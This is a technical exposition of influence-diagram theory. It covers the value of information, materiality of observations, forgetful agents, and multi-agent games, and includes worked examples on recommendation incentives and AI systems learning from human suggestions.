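A control path through a later decision works only if the agent responds to what it observes there. In the note example, the person at the door can see the weather and doesn't need to read the note. The person writing the note therefore has no reason to care what to write, even though the original graph has a directed path from the note to the payoff.

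Carey and colleagues apply this point to manipulation. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to bring about an outcome only if there is a directed path from its decision through the variable to the outcome. Wherever this path enters a later decision by the same agent, it must enter through a material observation.

For example, suppose an algorithm shows a user some posts today, which affect the user's answers to a survey about their interests. Tomorrow, the algorithm will see the answers and choose another post, and it will earn a reward of 1 if this post matches the user's interests. The two possible interests are equally likely, and today's posts don't change them. The answers indicate the right interest with probability 0.9 after varied posts and 0.6 after repetitive ones. The algorithm remembers which posts it showed.

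| | Repetitive posts today | Varied posts today |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm has to rely on the survey | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The algorithm already knows the user's interests | 1 | 1 |

If the algorithm already knows the user's interests, the survey answers are nonrequisite for tomorrow's decision, so it gains nothing by influencing them today. Showing that the posts affect the answers and that the algorithm reads the answers is therefore not enough to show that it has a reason to manipulate them. If the algorithm has to rely on the survey, it does have a reason to influence the answers, but in this model the reason is to make them more accurate.

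The condition has to hold for the particular path. In the envelope game, the agent's choice at $D$ reaches $D'$ through both $V$ and $R$. An agent that follows the optimal policy can infer the opened envelope's number from $X$, so observing $V$ doesn't increase its expected utility. If it couldn't see the bit inside, however, it would have to guess, and its best expected utility would fall from 2 to 1.5. The path through $R$ therefore meets the condition, but the path directly from $V$ to $D'$ doesn't.

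Incentives at one decision can also depend on what the agent does at another. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9–9, where the agent chooses one digit at a time and gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

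Carey therefore distinguishes between incentives present under all policies, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, and under at least one policy of any kind. Each condition implies the next. The incentive on the second digit is present under all optimal policies, because they all choose 9 first, but it isn't present under all policies.

The graphical criteria for a single decision can still rule out incentives when there are several decisions. One picks a decision, treats the others as chance nodes, and checks the criterion for a response, instrumental control or impact incentive. Carey shows that if the criterion isn't met, the incentive is absent in all four senses.

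This test can miss cases that the minimal reduction catches. In the survey example, a chance node in place of tomorrow's decision could follow the answers blindly, so the single-decision criterion allows an incentive to influence them. But if the algorithm already knows the user's interests, some optimal policy ignores the answers and gives the algorithm no incentive to influence them today. The incentive therefore isn't present under all optimal policies.

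### Agents that receive suggestions

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their criterion to a *supervision POMDP*, a model by Milli and colleagues (2017) in which a human repeatedly suggests actions to an AI system. (A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, models an agent that acts step by step in an environment it can't fully observe.) Van Merwijk and colleagues treat the human's policy as fixed, so the suggestions are chance nodes. When the AI system chooses each action, it observes only the corresponding suggestion.

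The removal procedure keeps every link in this graph, and each suggestion has an active path to the next reward. Van Merwijk and colleagues conclude that a suggestion can have positive value. This makes precise Milli and colleagues' claim that the system can learn about the reward from the human's orders. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1, each is equally likely to be the right one, and only the human knows which it is. If the human suggests the right action, seeing the suggestion is worth 0.5.

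The theorem applies only if the graph is soluble. This condition fails if the system's earlier actions have lasting effects on a part of the environment that it can't observe, because the best response to a suggestion may then depend on the rules it followed earlier. The example with two actions doesn't rely on the theorem, since the reward follows from one action with no later decision in between.

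In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a similar model, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot learns a human's goals by observing the human's actions. According to van Merwijk and colleagues, its graph differs only in that the human's actions also directly affect the next state of the environment. Under the criterion, the robot's observations of the human can again have value, which agrees with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' claim that the robot has an incentive to learn.

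The additional arrows matter if the AI system already knows what the human wants. In that case, a suggestion in a supervision POMDP that depends only on the human's goals has no info path, so it is worthless. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's action still has an info path through the next state. For example, a robot helping a human carry a table may know where the human wants to put it and still benefit from seeing which end the human lifts.

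Van Merwijk and colleagues also added their criterion to *pycid*, an open-source Python library for analysing influence diagrams. The library's earlier test worked only for graphs with a single decision.

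## Agents that forget, and decisions that carry messages

The complete criterion for several decisions doesn't cover the links through which an agent remembers its own earlier decisions. It also applies only to soluble graphs, where the agent can optimise each decision without knowing the rules it used for earlier ones. These two limits are connected, because an agent that has forgotten an observation may still remember the decision it made after seeing it, and it can use that decision to leave itself a message.

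### Remembering what one did

Take the spare key again, with a link for remembering the hiding place:

$$D \to D' \to U, \qquad D \to U.$$

Here $D$ is where the person hides the key and $D'$ is where they look for it. Remembering $D$ has zero value in every model on this graph. The person observes nothing before hiding the key, so there is an optimal policy in which they always hide it in the same place and look there. That policy works just as well without the link $D \to D'$.

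Now suppose someone hears on the evening news whether tomorrow's train is cancelled, and puts either walking boots or office shoes by the door. By morning they have forgotten the news, but they see the shoes and decide whether to walk or go to the station. The graph is

$$Z \to D \to D' \to U, \qquad Z \to U,$$

where $Z$ is the news, $D$ the shoes and $D'$ the morning decision. In the model that Carey and colleagues build on this graph, $Z$ is a fair bit and the payoff is 1 if $D' = Z$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that remembers $D$ can choose $D = Z$ and then $D' = D$, and earn 1 every time. Without the link it earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. Remembering the decision is therefore worth 0.5, even though the shoes have no direct effect on the payoff.

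The boots mean "cancelled" only to someone who knows which rule they followed the night before. This makes the graph insoluble, because the path $\Pi_D \to D \leftarrow Z \to U$ from the policy node of $D$ is active when the agent chooses $D'$.

Some graphs contain both patterns. Suppose the agent observes a fair bit $V$ at $D$ and remembers only $D$ at $D'$, and that $V$, $D$ and $D'$ all have arrows to $U$. The remembered decision then has two possible info paths, and the matching game gives memory a value on only one of them:

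| Info path | The payoff is 1 if | Best with memory | Best without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D \to U$ | $D' = D$ | 1 | 1 |
| $D \leftarrow V \to U$ | $D' = V$ | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first model, the agent can always choose 1 at both decisions. The path $D \to U$ carries only the agent's own choice. The agent can fix that choice in advance, but not the value of $V$. An info path from a remembered decision must therefore start by going backwards along an arrow, to a chance node that the agent observed when making that decision and can't otherwise work out later.

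Lee and Bareinboim prove a related result in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*. An agent that can choose what to observe never needs to observe its own decisions, because it can observe whatever those decisions were based on. For example, someone who can check the train times in the morning doesn't need to look at the shoes.

### Decisions the agent can work out

This argument assumes that the agent follows deterministic rules. Lee and Bareinboim prove that some optimal policy is always deterministic, so the assumption does not limit how well the agent can do. With several decisions, the agent can remove the randomness from one rule at a time.

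Under a deterministic policy, anyone who knows the policy and all the observations at a decision also knows the decision. For a set of nodes $S$, the set of *implied variables* $\lceil S \rceil$ records everything that becomes known in this way:

1. Start with $S$.
2. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to add.

A decision with no observations belongs to $\lceil S \rceil$ for every $S$, including the empty set. In the spare-key graph, $\lceil \{D'\} \rceil = \{D, D'\}$, so the hiding place counts as known and blocks the path $D \to U$. In the train graph, $D$ depends on the news, so $\lceil \{D'\} \rceil$ is just $\{D'\}$ and the path $D \leftarrow Z \to U$ stays active. Ordinary d-separation does not distinguish these cases because it has to allow for randomised rules.

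Implied variables also explain why an agent that remembers all its observations doesn't need to remember its decisions, since it can work them out from what it saw.

### Mixed policy scopes

An influence diagram fixes which variables are decisions and what the agent observes at each. Lee and Bareinboim let the agent choose both. A *mixed policy scope* is a list of pairs $\langle D, C_D \rangle$, where $D$ is a variable the agent will set and $C_D$ is the set of observations it will use to set it. Variables the agent doesn't set keep their natural behaviour. The resulting graph must be acyclic.

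Their main example has two variables that the agent may set, $A$ and $B$, and two that it may observe, $A$ and $C$. This allows 15 scopes. There are two hidden fair bits, $G$ and $H$, and a noise bit $\varepsilon$ that is 1 with probability 0.2. If the agent does nothing,

$$C = G, \qquad A = G \oplus \varepsilon, \qquad B = H \oplus A \oplus C,$$

and the payoff is 1 if $C = 1$ or $B = H$, and 0 otherwise.

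| What the agent sets | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| $A$, after seeing $C$ | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$, after seeing everything it can | 0.75 |

Setting $A = C$ removes the noise and makes $B$ equal to $H$. An agent that also sets $B$ does worse because it can't see $H$, which $B$ would have matched if left alone. This is consistent with the rule that information never hurts a single agent, because the loss comes from controlling $B$.

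Once we fix a scope, we have an ordinary influence diagram again. Lee and Bareinboim then ask which observations the agent can drop without lowering its best expected utility.

### Dropping several links together

Some observations look useful only because several decisions rely on them. Suppose a commuter parks on the upper or lower level of a garage, $D$. In the evening they have forgotten where the car is and choose a level to search, $D'$. The parking ticket is red or blue at random, and they see its colour $T$ on both occasions. In the evening they also see whether the lift is working, $L$. The arrows are

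$$T \to D, \quad T \to D', \quad L \to D', \quad D \to U, \quad D' \to U, \quad L \to U.$$

The removal test for soluble graphs keeps every link here. The ticket has the info path $T \to D \to U$ in the evening and $T \to D' \to U$ in the morning. A commuter who parks on the lower level on red days and the upper level on blue days can use the ticket to find the car, but a commuter who always parks on the lower level doesn't need it.

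For example, suppose finding the car is worth 10 points, and searching the upper level loses 4 points when the lift is broken, which is half the time. Going by the colour scores 10 on red days and an average of 8 on blue days, for an overall average of 9. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the commuter does at least as well by treating every ticket as red, which scores 10. The same reasoning applies to any rule that uses the colour, as long as the commuter pretends to see the same colour both times.

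Lee and Bareinboim's criterion generalises this argument. The analyst picks a set of decisions $\mathbf{D}$, a set $\mathbf{N}$ containing the observations to drop, and possibly some hidden causes $\mathbf{H}$. Let $\mathbf{K}$ be the other observations at those decisions, excluding remembered decisions in $\mathbf{D}$. The criterion requires an order of the variables in $\mathbf{D}$, $\mathbf{N}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ that meets three conditions. Carey and colleagues call these conditions *LB-factorizability*. A subscript $\prec K$ restricts a set to the variables that come before $K$ in the order.

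1. $U \perp \Pi_{\mathbf{D}} \mid \lceil \mathbf{D} \cup \mathbf{K} \rceil$. Given the choices and the kept observations, the rules behind the choices carry no further information about the payoff.
2. $K \perp \Pi_{\mathbf{D}_{\prec K}},\, \mathbf{N}_{\prec K},\, \mathbf{H} \mid \lceil (\mathbf{D} \cup \mathbf{K})_{\prec K} \rceil$ for every $K$ in $\mathbf{K}$. Given the earlier choices and kept observations, each kept observation is independent of the earlier rules, the earlier variables in $\mathbf{N}$ and the hidden causes.
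3. The variables before each decision in $\mathbf{D}$ include everything the agent observes there and none of the decision's descendants.

In the garage, the sets are $\mathbf{D} = \{D, D'\}$, $\mathbf{N} = \{T\}$ and $\mathbf{K} = \{L\}$. No hidden causes are needed, and the order $T, D, L, D'$ works. The first condition holds because the ticket affects the payoff only through the two choices. It would fail if a red ticket gave a discount, since the path $\Pi_D \to D \leftarrow T \to U$ would then be active. The second holds because the lift is unrelated to the ticket and the parking choice. The third holds because the commuter sees the ticket before parking, and both the ticket and the lift before searching.

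Any acyclic graph has an order that meets the third condition, but the second and third conditions together can rule out a graph. Suppose both the ticket and the parking choice affected the lift. The third condition would then put the ticket before the parking choice and the parking choice before the lift. The second condition would fail, because the lift would depend on the ticket even given the parking choice.

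When all three conditions hold, the dropped observations affect expected utility only through the agent's rules, so the analyst can try to replace them with fixed values. The agent must also be able to work out the replacement values at each decision from the observations it keeps. For the ticket, a constant is enough. But if the lift affected the ticket's colour, the best replacement colour might depend on the lift, which the commuter can't see in the morning. The three conditions would still hold with the order $L, T, D, D'$, but this further requirement would fail. It should fail, because the commuter could then learn about the lift from the ticket before parking.

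The criterion is sound, and it can also show that remembering where the key is hidden is worthless. Nobody has yet proved that the criterion is complete.

### The theorem of 2024

Carey and colleagues prove part of what completeness requires. Their theorem makes three assumptions about the whole graph:

- **A.** Every decision has a control path.
- **B.** Every observation $X$ at every decision $D$ has a path to $U$ that is active given $D$ and the other observations at $D$.
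- **C.** For every link $X \to D$, the policy node $\Pi_D$ has an active path to $U$ given $\lceil S \rceil$. Here $S$ contains all the decisions and everything the agent observes at any of them, except $X$ itself and, if $X$ is a decision, whatever the agent observes only there.

The path in C must begin $\Pi_D \to D \leftarrow X$, because $D$ and its other observations are known. So C requires $X$ to be informative about the payoff even to someone who knows every choice and nearly every other observation in the problem.

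If all three assumptions hold, for every link $X \to D$ in the graph there is a model in which $X$ is material for $D$. The graph need not be soluble, and $X$ may be a remembered decision. A and B are necessary, because an observation that lacks either a control path or an info path has no value. The train graph meets all three assumptions, but the garage graph fails C because the ticket has no active path to the payoff once both choices are known.

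Assumption C also guarantees that a remembered decision $X$ has a chance parent outside $\lceil S \rceil$, which provides the backward exit it needs. Otherwise, all of $X$'s observations would be in $\lceil S \rceil$, since every other decision is already in $S$. $X$ would then be an implied variable, and every path from it would be blocked, contrary to C.

### Paths for a forgetful agent

The proof selects three kinds of path.

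The *control path* runs from a chance node $A$ through the link $X \to D$ to $U$. If $X$ is a chance node, then $A$ is $X$ itself. If $X$ is a remembered decision, $A$ is one of its chance parents, so that the decision can carry information about $A$.

Each decision on the control path also needs an info path for the observation that precedes it on that path. This info path may start by running backwards along the control path. If it does, the proof uses only the part after the two paths separate, called the *truncated info path*. For example, to give value to remembering the shoes, the control path is $Z \to D \to D' \to U$ and the info path is $D \leftarrow Z \to U$. The step from $D$ back to $Z$ is already on the control path, so the truncated info path is $Z \to U$.

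Finally, each collider on an info path has an *auxiliary path*, which follows the arrows from the collider to $U$. In the soluble case, the corresponding path led to the decision that needed the collider's value. A forgetful agent may see the collider only at a different decision, which then has to pass the value on.

### A decision that leaks the answer

Such a decision can also pass on too much. Suppose the agent makes a decision $E$ before $D$, and the arrows are

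$$X \to W \leftarrow V \to U, \qquad X \to E, \quad W \to E, \quad E \to D, \quad X \to D, \quad D \to U.$$

At $E$ the agent sees $X$ and $W$. At $D$ it sees $X$ and remembers $E$, but it has forgotten $W$. We want a model in which the link $X \to D$ has value.

The exclusive-or game sets $W = X \oplus V$ and gives utility 1 if $D = V$. With one decision, the agent needed $X$ to decode $W$. Here it can decode $W$ at $E$ by choosing $E = X \oplus W = V$, and then choose $D = E$. It gets utility 1 without seeing $X$ at $D$, so the link from $X$ to $D$ has no value in this model.

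The trouble is that $V$ is a single bit and $E$ has room for all of it. Carey and colleagues therefore make $V$ longer while leaving $E$ with only two options. They reuse the idea of naming a position and its bit:

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| $X$ | A fair bit, which serves as a position |
| $V$ | Two independent fair bits, $V[0]$ and $V[1]$ |
| $W$ | $V[X]$, the bit at position $X$ |
| $E$ | 0 or 1 |
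| $D$ | A pair $(i, j)$, claiming that position $i$ holds bit $j$ |
| $U$ | 1 if $V[i] = j$, otherwise 0 |

An agent that sees $X$ at $D$ can choose $E = W$ and $D = (X, E)$ and always be right. If it doesn't see $X$ at $D$, $E$ would have to convey both a position and a bit. These have four equally likely combinations, but $E$ can lead to only two different answers. So at most two combinations get an answer that is certain to be right, and in the other two the agent does no better than an even guess. Its best expected payoff is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so seeing $X$ at $D$ is worth 0.25. If $E$ had four options, it could convey both the position and the bit, and seeing $X$ at $D$ would again be worth zero.

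### Why the strings grow so fast

An info path can have several colliders. Write $S_0$ for the position at the start of the path, $S_1, \dots, S_m$ for the sources after it, and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ for the colliders between them. Each source is a random string, and each collider shows one bit of the next string:

$$C_i = S_i[S_{i-1}].$$

All of $S_{i-1}$ serves as an address in $S_i$. An address of $\ell$ bits can pick out $2^\ell$ positions, so if $S_{i-1}$ has $\ell$ bits, $S_i$ needs $2^\ell$. Starting from a one-bit address, the next four strings have 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 bits. The probabilities still take an ordinary finite form, but such a model is unlikely to arise in practice.

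In the construction for soluble graphs, the later colliders showed the exclusive-or of whole strings. A forgetful agent could pass these long signals along through other decisions. If each collider shows only one bit, little information can leak this way.

The agent's answer is the starting address and one bit for each collider. An answer is *consistent* if all these values are correct. The payoff depends only on the answer and the last string, so it can't reward consistency directly. Instead, it rewards *compatibility*. An answer is compatible if, given the actual last string, some choice of earlier strings would make it consistent.

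Agents can therefore be right by luck. In the game above, suppose $X = 0$ and $V = 01$. The answers $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are both compatible, but only $(0,0)$ is consistent. If $V$ had been 00, an agent that answers $(1,1)$ would have had the same observations and been wrong. Carey and colleagues prove that, for any number of colliders, whenever an agent gives an inconsistent answer, some other set of strings produces the same observations and makes that answer incompatible. Every set of strings has positive probability, so an optimal agent must give consistent answers with probability one.

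### The two cases of the proof

We still have to show that an agent without the link $X \to D$ can't always be consistent. Let the starting address have $k$ bits. Let $b$ be the largest number of observations at any decision, and $c$ the largest number of chosen paths through any node.

**If the next node after $D$ on the control path is a chance node or the payoff**, the value the agent chooses at $D$ is recorded, and any later decision on the control path has to pass it on correctly for the agent to earn the full payoff. The agent therefore has to produce all $2^k$ addresses at $D$, each at the right time. Without $X$, each observation at $D$ carries at most one bit for each path through it, so the observations carry at most $bc$ bits in total. If $k$ is larger than $bc$, a deterministic rule has too few possible inputs to produce $2^k$ different outputs.

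If the next node is another decision, $D'$, the agent may not need to state the address at $D$, because it can use a private code between $D$ and $D'$, or might see the address again at $D'$. The proof relies instead on the string that the address refers to.

Consider the graph

$$X \to D, \quad Q \to D, \quad D \to D', \quad X \to D', \quad D' \to U, \quad X \to U, \quad Q \to U.$$

Let $X$ be an address of $k$ bits and $Q$ a random string of $2^k$ bits. The options at $D$ and $D'$ are pairs of an address and a bit. The agent earns 1 if the address it gives at $D'$ is $X$, and another 1 if the bit it gives is the one at that address in $Q$. An agent that sees $X$ at $D$ looks up the right bit, passes on the pair and earns 2. An agent that doesn't see $X$ until $D'$ has to pass on enough at $D$ to answer for any address:

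| Bits in $X$ | Options at $D$ | Possible strings $Q$ | Can $D$ convey all of $Q$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | No |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | No |

With a one-bit address, the agent can pass on the whole string, so seeing $X$ at $D$ has no value. With a two-bit address, an agent that does not see $X$ at $D$ must make the same choice there for two different strings. These strings differ at some position. When $X$ is that position, the agent gives the same answer at $D'$ for both strings and loses at least one of its two payoffs for one of them. So $X$ has positive value at $D$, even though the agent sees it again at $D'$.

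In general, the agent may have other observations at $D$, which take at most $2^{bc}$ values between them, and $D$ has at most $2^{k+c}$ options. For each string, the agent's rule at $D$ assigns an option to every combination of the other observations. There are at most $(2^{k+c})^{2^{bc}}$ such assignments, so two strings must share one if

$$2^k > (k + c)\,2^{bc}.$$

Some $k$ always satisfies this, because the left side doubles with each extra bit while the right side grows by a fixed amount. The same $k$ is also large enough for the first case. The published proof requires only $2^k > (k+c)\,bc$, which is too weak. With $b = c = 10$, this condition allows $k = 12$, but the first case needs $k$ above 100. Using a longer address fixes the proof without changing the theorem.

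### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that Lee and Bareinboim's first condition is necessary in this sense. If it fails for every observation in a graph, in the way assumption C describes, and the graph also satisfies A and B, then no graphical test can rule out any of the observations. The theorem assumes this failure for every observation because, as with soluble graphs, the proof also needs info paths for the observations at later decisions.

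The theorem doesn't show that the second condition, the third condition, or the further requirement about replacement values is necessary, so it doesn't show that the criterion as a whole is complete. In his thesis, Carey describes it as a step toward a complete criterion.

Even some simple graphs fall outside it. Suppose a message passes through two decisions before the agent uses it:

$$Z \to D_1 \to D_2 \to D_3 \to U, \qquad Z \to U.$$

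The agent earns 1 in the matching game by copying $Z$ at each step, but only 0.5 without the link $D_2 \to D_3$, so remembering $D_2$ is valuable. However, the agent observes only $D_1$ at $D_2$, so $D_2$ is an implied variable once $D_1$ is known, and assumption C fails. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion doesn't wrongly rule out the link, because the agent can't work out a replacement for $D_2$ at $D_3$. The example is therefore not a counterexample to completeness, but a general proof would have to cover it.

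As a first step toward the remaining conditions, Carey and colleagues prove that if an observation can't meet all three conditions together with the decisions that use it, the graph still has an info path and a control path with a common end. That end may be another observation instead of the payoff, as in the envelope game, where the first decision matters because of what the agent sees later. Turning these paths into a model is difficult because, in an insoluble graph, the agent may observe a node in the middle of an info path at some other decision and pass on information that the modeller wants to keep from it.

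Sometimes the modeller can hide the information with noise. In one of their examples, the agent at $D$ sees $X$, an earlier decision $E$ and a chance node $C$ that copies $X$. The model limits $E$ to one bit and makes $C$ wrong 1% of the time. The agent gets a main payoff of 10 for correctly naming a position and its bit, and a second payoff of at most 1. With $X$, it earns 10.99 on average. Without $X$, it can rely on $C$ for the position, but when $C$ is wrong the agent's answer is right only half the time, so the main payoff averages $10 \times (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5) = 9.95$. Alternatively, it can decide in advance to always use position 0, which secures the main payoff but reduces the second to 0.5. Either way, it earns at most 10.95, so $X$ is worth at least 0.04.

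Adding two decisions to the same graph makes this model fail. The new decisions, $F$ and $G$, are there to carry the value of $C$ to the payoff. But the agent can choose $G = F \oplus X$ and then recover $X$ at $D$ by computing $F \oplus G$, so it earns the maximum of 11 without the link $X \to D$. Carey and colleagues call this *superimposition*, because the agent lays one message over another that the decisions already carry. The link could still have value in another model on the graph, but nobody has found such a model or proved that none exists, so the graph could turn out to be evidence for or against completeness.

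The question still appears to be open. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) still present the criterion as a sufficient condition for dropping observations and do not claim that it is necessary. Berker and colleagues study a separate problem, in which the analyst knows the decision tree. In that problem, computing the value of recall, the most an agent could gain by no longer forgetting, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger, so computing the value of recall is probably harder than computing the value of perfect information for an agent that forgets nothing. The result assumes that the agent can always tell whether it has already passed a given decision point. Berker and colleagues leave for future work, among other questions, how hard it is to compute the value of perfect information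 for an agent that forgets.

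## When other players act in the same graph

So far, a single agent has made all the decisions, each time to maximise the same total utility. If the decisions belong to different players with different payoffs, an extra observation can make the player who receives it worse off. An observation without an info path can also make a player better off.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced the *multi-agent influence diagram*, an influence diagram in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to one player. Each player tries to maximise the expected sum of their own utility nodes. A player's strategy has one rule for each of their decisions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

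### An observation that hurts its owner

Suppose a used car is good or bad with equal probability. A good car is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. The buyer can't tell whether the car is good. The buyer decides whether to offer a fixed price of 5, and the seller then decides whether to accept.

If the seller can't tell either, keeping the car is worth 4 on average, so the seller accepts. The buyer pays 5 for a car worth 6 on average, so making the offer gains the buyer 1.

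Now suppose the seller inspects the car first, and the buyer knows this. The seller would keep a good car, which is worth 8, and sell a bad one. If the buyer offered 5, they would get either nothing or a car worth 2, and would lose 1.5 on average. So the buyer makes no offer, and the seller is left with a car worth 4 on average.

| | Buyer's choice | Seller's expected payoff | Buyer's expected payoff |
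|---|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't inspect the car | Offer | 5 | 1 |
| Seller inspects it, and the buyer knows | No offer | 4 | 0 |
| Seller inspects it in secret | Offer | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The inspection is worth $6.5 - 5 = 1.5$ to the seller if it is secret, but $4 - 5 = -1$ if the buyer knows about it. Unlike a lone agent, the seller can be worse off with an observation it is free to ignore. Once the buyer has made an offer, a seller who sees that the car is good does better to refuse. The buyer anticipates this, so the seller would gain from a binding promise not to look.

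The game without an inspection has another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer makes no offer because the seller would refuse any. This equilibrium depends on a threat that the seller would have no reason to carry out, so the table uses *subgame-perfect* equilibria, which exclude such threats. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extends subgame perfection and other refinements of Nash equilibrium to multi-agent diagrams.

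### Whose best rule depends on whose

The inspection hurts the seller because the buyer's best choice depends on the seller's rule. Koller and Milch (2003) call a decision $D'$ *strategically relevant* to $D$ if the owner of $D$ has to consider the rule at $D'$ to find the best rule at $D$. They test for this with a graph property called *s-reachability*.

The test uses a policy node $\Pi_{D'}$, the extra parent that stands for the rule at $D'$. Let $\mathbf{U}^i_D$ be the utility nodes that descend from $D$ and belong to its owner, player $i$. Then $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$ if

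$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp \mathbf{U}^i_D \;\mid\; \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D).$$

This is the condition for an info path that starts at $\Pi_{D'}$, as if the other decision's rule were a variable that player $i$ can't observe. The main difference from the single-agent definition is that only player $i$'s payoffs count. If all the decisions belong to one agent, the same condition appears in the test for solubility. Van Merwijk and colleagues note that Milch and Koller call solubility "sufficient recall".

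In the car game, let $O$ be the offer and $S$ the seller's decision. When the buyer chooses $O$, the path $\Pi_S \to S \to U_{\text{buyer}}$ is active, so the buyer has to consider the seller's rule. When the seller chooses $S$, seeing the offer blocks every path from $\Pi_O$, so the seller doesn't need to know the buyer's rule. We can therefore find the seller's best rule first and then the buyer's.

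Koller and Milch prove that if $D'$ is not s-reachable from $D$, the rule at $D'$ never matters for optimising $D$, and that if $D'$ is s-reachable, its rule matters in at least one model on the graph. They use this test to split a large game into smaller ones that an analyst can solve in sequence. If two decisions are relevant to each other, as when two people choose at the same time where to meet, the analyst has to solve them together.

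The test also gives a condition under which information can't hurt a player who makes a single decision. The condition is that, with the new information link added, the player's decision isn't relevant to any other player's decision. The link then doesn't change which rules are in equilibrium among the other players. As long as they don't switch from one equilibrium to another, we can treat their rules as fixed, so the player faces a single-agent problem, where information never has negative value.

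### Information that players can ignore

In a single-agent problem, removing a nonrequisite link never lowers the best expected utility. The corresponding result for games is about equilibria. If $X$ has no info path for a decision $D$, counting only the payoffs of $D$'s owner, then any strategies that are in equilibrium without the link $X \to D$ remain in equilibrium when we restore it. With the other players' rules fixed, the owner faces a single-agent problem in which observing $X$ at $D$ is worth nothing. The other players have the same options as before and nobody's rule has changed, so they still can't gain by deviating.

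But the original game may have equilibria that the reduced game lacks. Suppose a broker knows which of two funds is good and recommends one to a client. Each fund is equally likely to be the good one. The client gains 1 from buying the good fund, loses 2 from buying the bad one, and gets 0 from buying neither. The broker earns a commission of 1 on either fund. With $X$ for the good fund, $R$ for the recommendation and $P$ for the purchase, the arrows are

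$$X \to R \to P \to U_{\text{broker}}, \qquad X \to U_{\text{client}} \leftarrow P.$$

$X$ has no info path to the broker's payoff, because the only path between them goes through $R$. If we remove the link $X \to R$, the recommendation gives no information about the funds. Buying then has an expected payoff of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$, so the client doesn't buy, and both players get 0 in every equilibrium. With the link, there is an equilibrium in which the broker recommends the good fund, the client buys it, and both get 1. The broker has no reason to lie because the commission is the same either way.

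The observation is therefore worth 1 to the broker in this equilibrium, even though it has no info path. In another equilibrium, the client ignores the broker and the observation is worth nothing. The single-agent certificate of zero value shows only that the players can ignore an observation in equilibrium; they may still lose something by ignoring it.

Milch and Koller's 2008 report *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* gives an algorithm for removing such links. Antos and Pfeffer's *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012, first presented in 2008) includes it in its own method. The algorithm starts with all information links off. It switches on the link $X \to D$ if $X$ has an active path, using only links that are already on, to a payoff of $D$'s owner, given $D$ and $D$'s other observations. It repeats this until no further link qualifies.

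This can remove links that the one-at-a-time test keeps. In the commuter example, each link from the parking ticket is requisite only because of the other, so if both start switched off, neither qualifies. The same happens when two drivers approach a crossing and both see a traffic light. The light affects their payoffs only through their decisions, so the algorithm removes the links from the light to both decisions. The commuter loses nothing by ignoring the ticket, but the drivers lose the equilibrium in which they use the light to decide whose turn it is. In the equilibria that remain, either the same driver always gives way or both choose at random and sometimes crash.

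### Four reasons to care about a choice

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, study when a player has any reason to prefer one action to another. They identify four *reasoning patterns*, each with its own arrangement of paths. In the table, player A makes decision $D$ and has payoff $U_A$, and player B makes decision $N$ and has payoff $U_B$. Dashed arrows are again directed paths.

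| Pattern | Paths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | $D \dashrightarrow U_A$, with no other decision in between | Someone takes an umbrella to stay dry. |
| Manipulation | $D \dashrightarrow N \dashrightarrow U_A$, and $D \dashrightarrow U_B$ without passing through $N$ | An employer offers a bonus to make a worker finish early. |
| Signalling | $D \dashrightarrow N \dashrightarrow U_A$, and $D \dashleftarrow C \dashrightarrow U_B$, where $C$ is also informative about $U_A$ | A conscientious worker does a first job well to get a better offer for the next. |
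| Revealing or denying | $D \dashrightarrow N \dashrightarrow U_A$, and $D \dashrightarrow R \dashleftarrow Q \dashrightarrow U_B$, where B observes $R$ | A seller decides whether to let the buyer's mechanic inspect a car. |

The table shows the simplest forms. The path from $D$ to $N$ contains no other decisions, but the remaining paths may pass through decisions with their own reasoning patterns. The paths that make $D$ informative about $U_B$ must be active given what B observes.

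All four patterns include a control path from $D$ to player A's payoff. If that path passes through B's decision, B needs a reason to respond to what A does, just as a lone agent needs a reason to respond to its own earlier choice. An info path from $D$ to B's payoff gives B that reason. This path can follow the arrows all the way (manipulation), start backwards from $D$ (signalling), or start forwards and turn around at a collider that B observes (revealing or denying). In all three patterns, B's choice lies on A's control path, so the graph with B's rule held fixed admits an instrumental control incentive for A on B's choice.

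Signalling has an additional condition because A must have a reason to let $D$ depend on $C$. The broker doesn't meet this condition, because which fund is good matters to the client but doesn't affect the commission. If the broker received a share of the client's profit, the graph would have the arrow $X \to U_{\text{broker}}$, and the recommendation would fit the signalling pattern.

Antos and Pfeffer find all four patterns in a game with two rounds. In each round, a principal offers a price for a task and an agent chooses high or low effort. The agent is either a good type, who prefers high effort, or a bad type, who prefers low effort, and the principal can't see which. The result of the first task updates the agent's reputation, which the principal considers when making the second offer.

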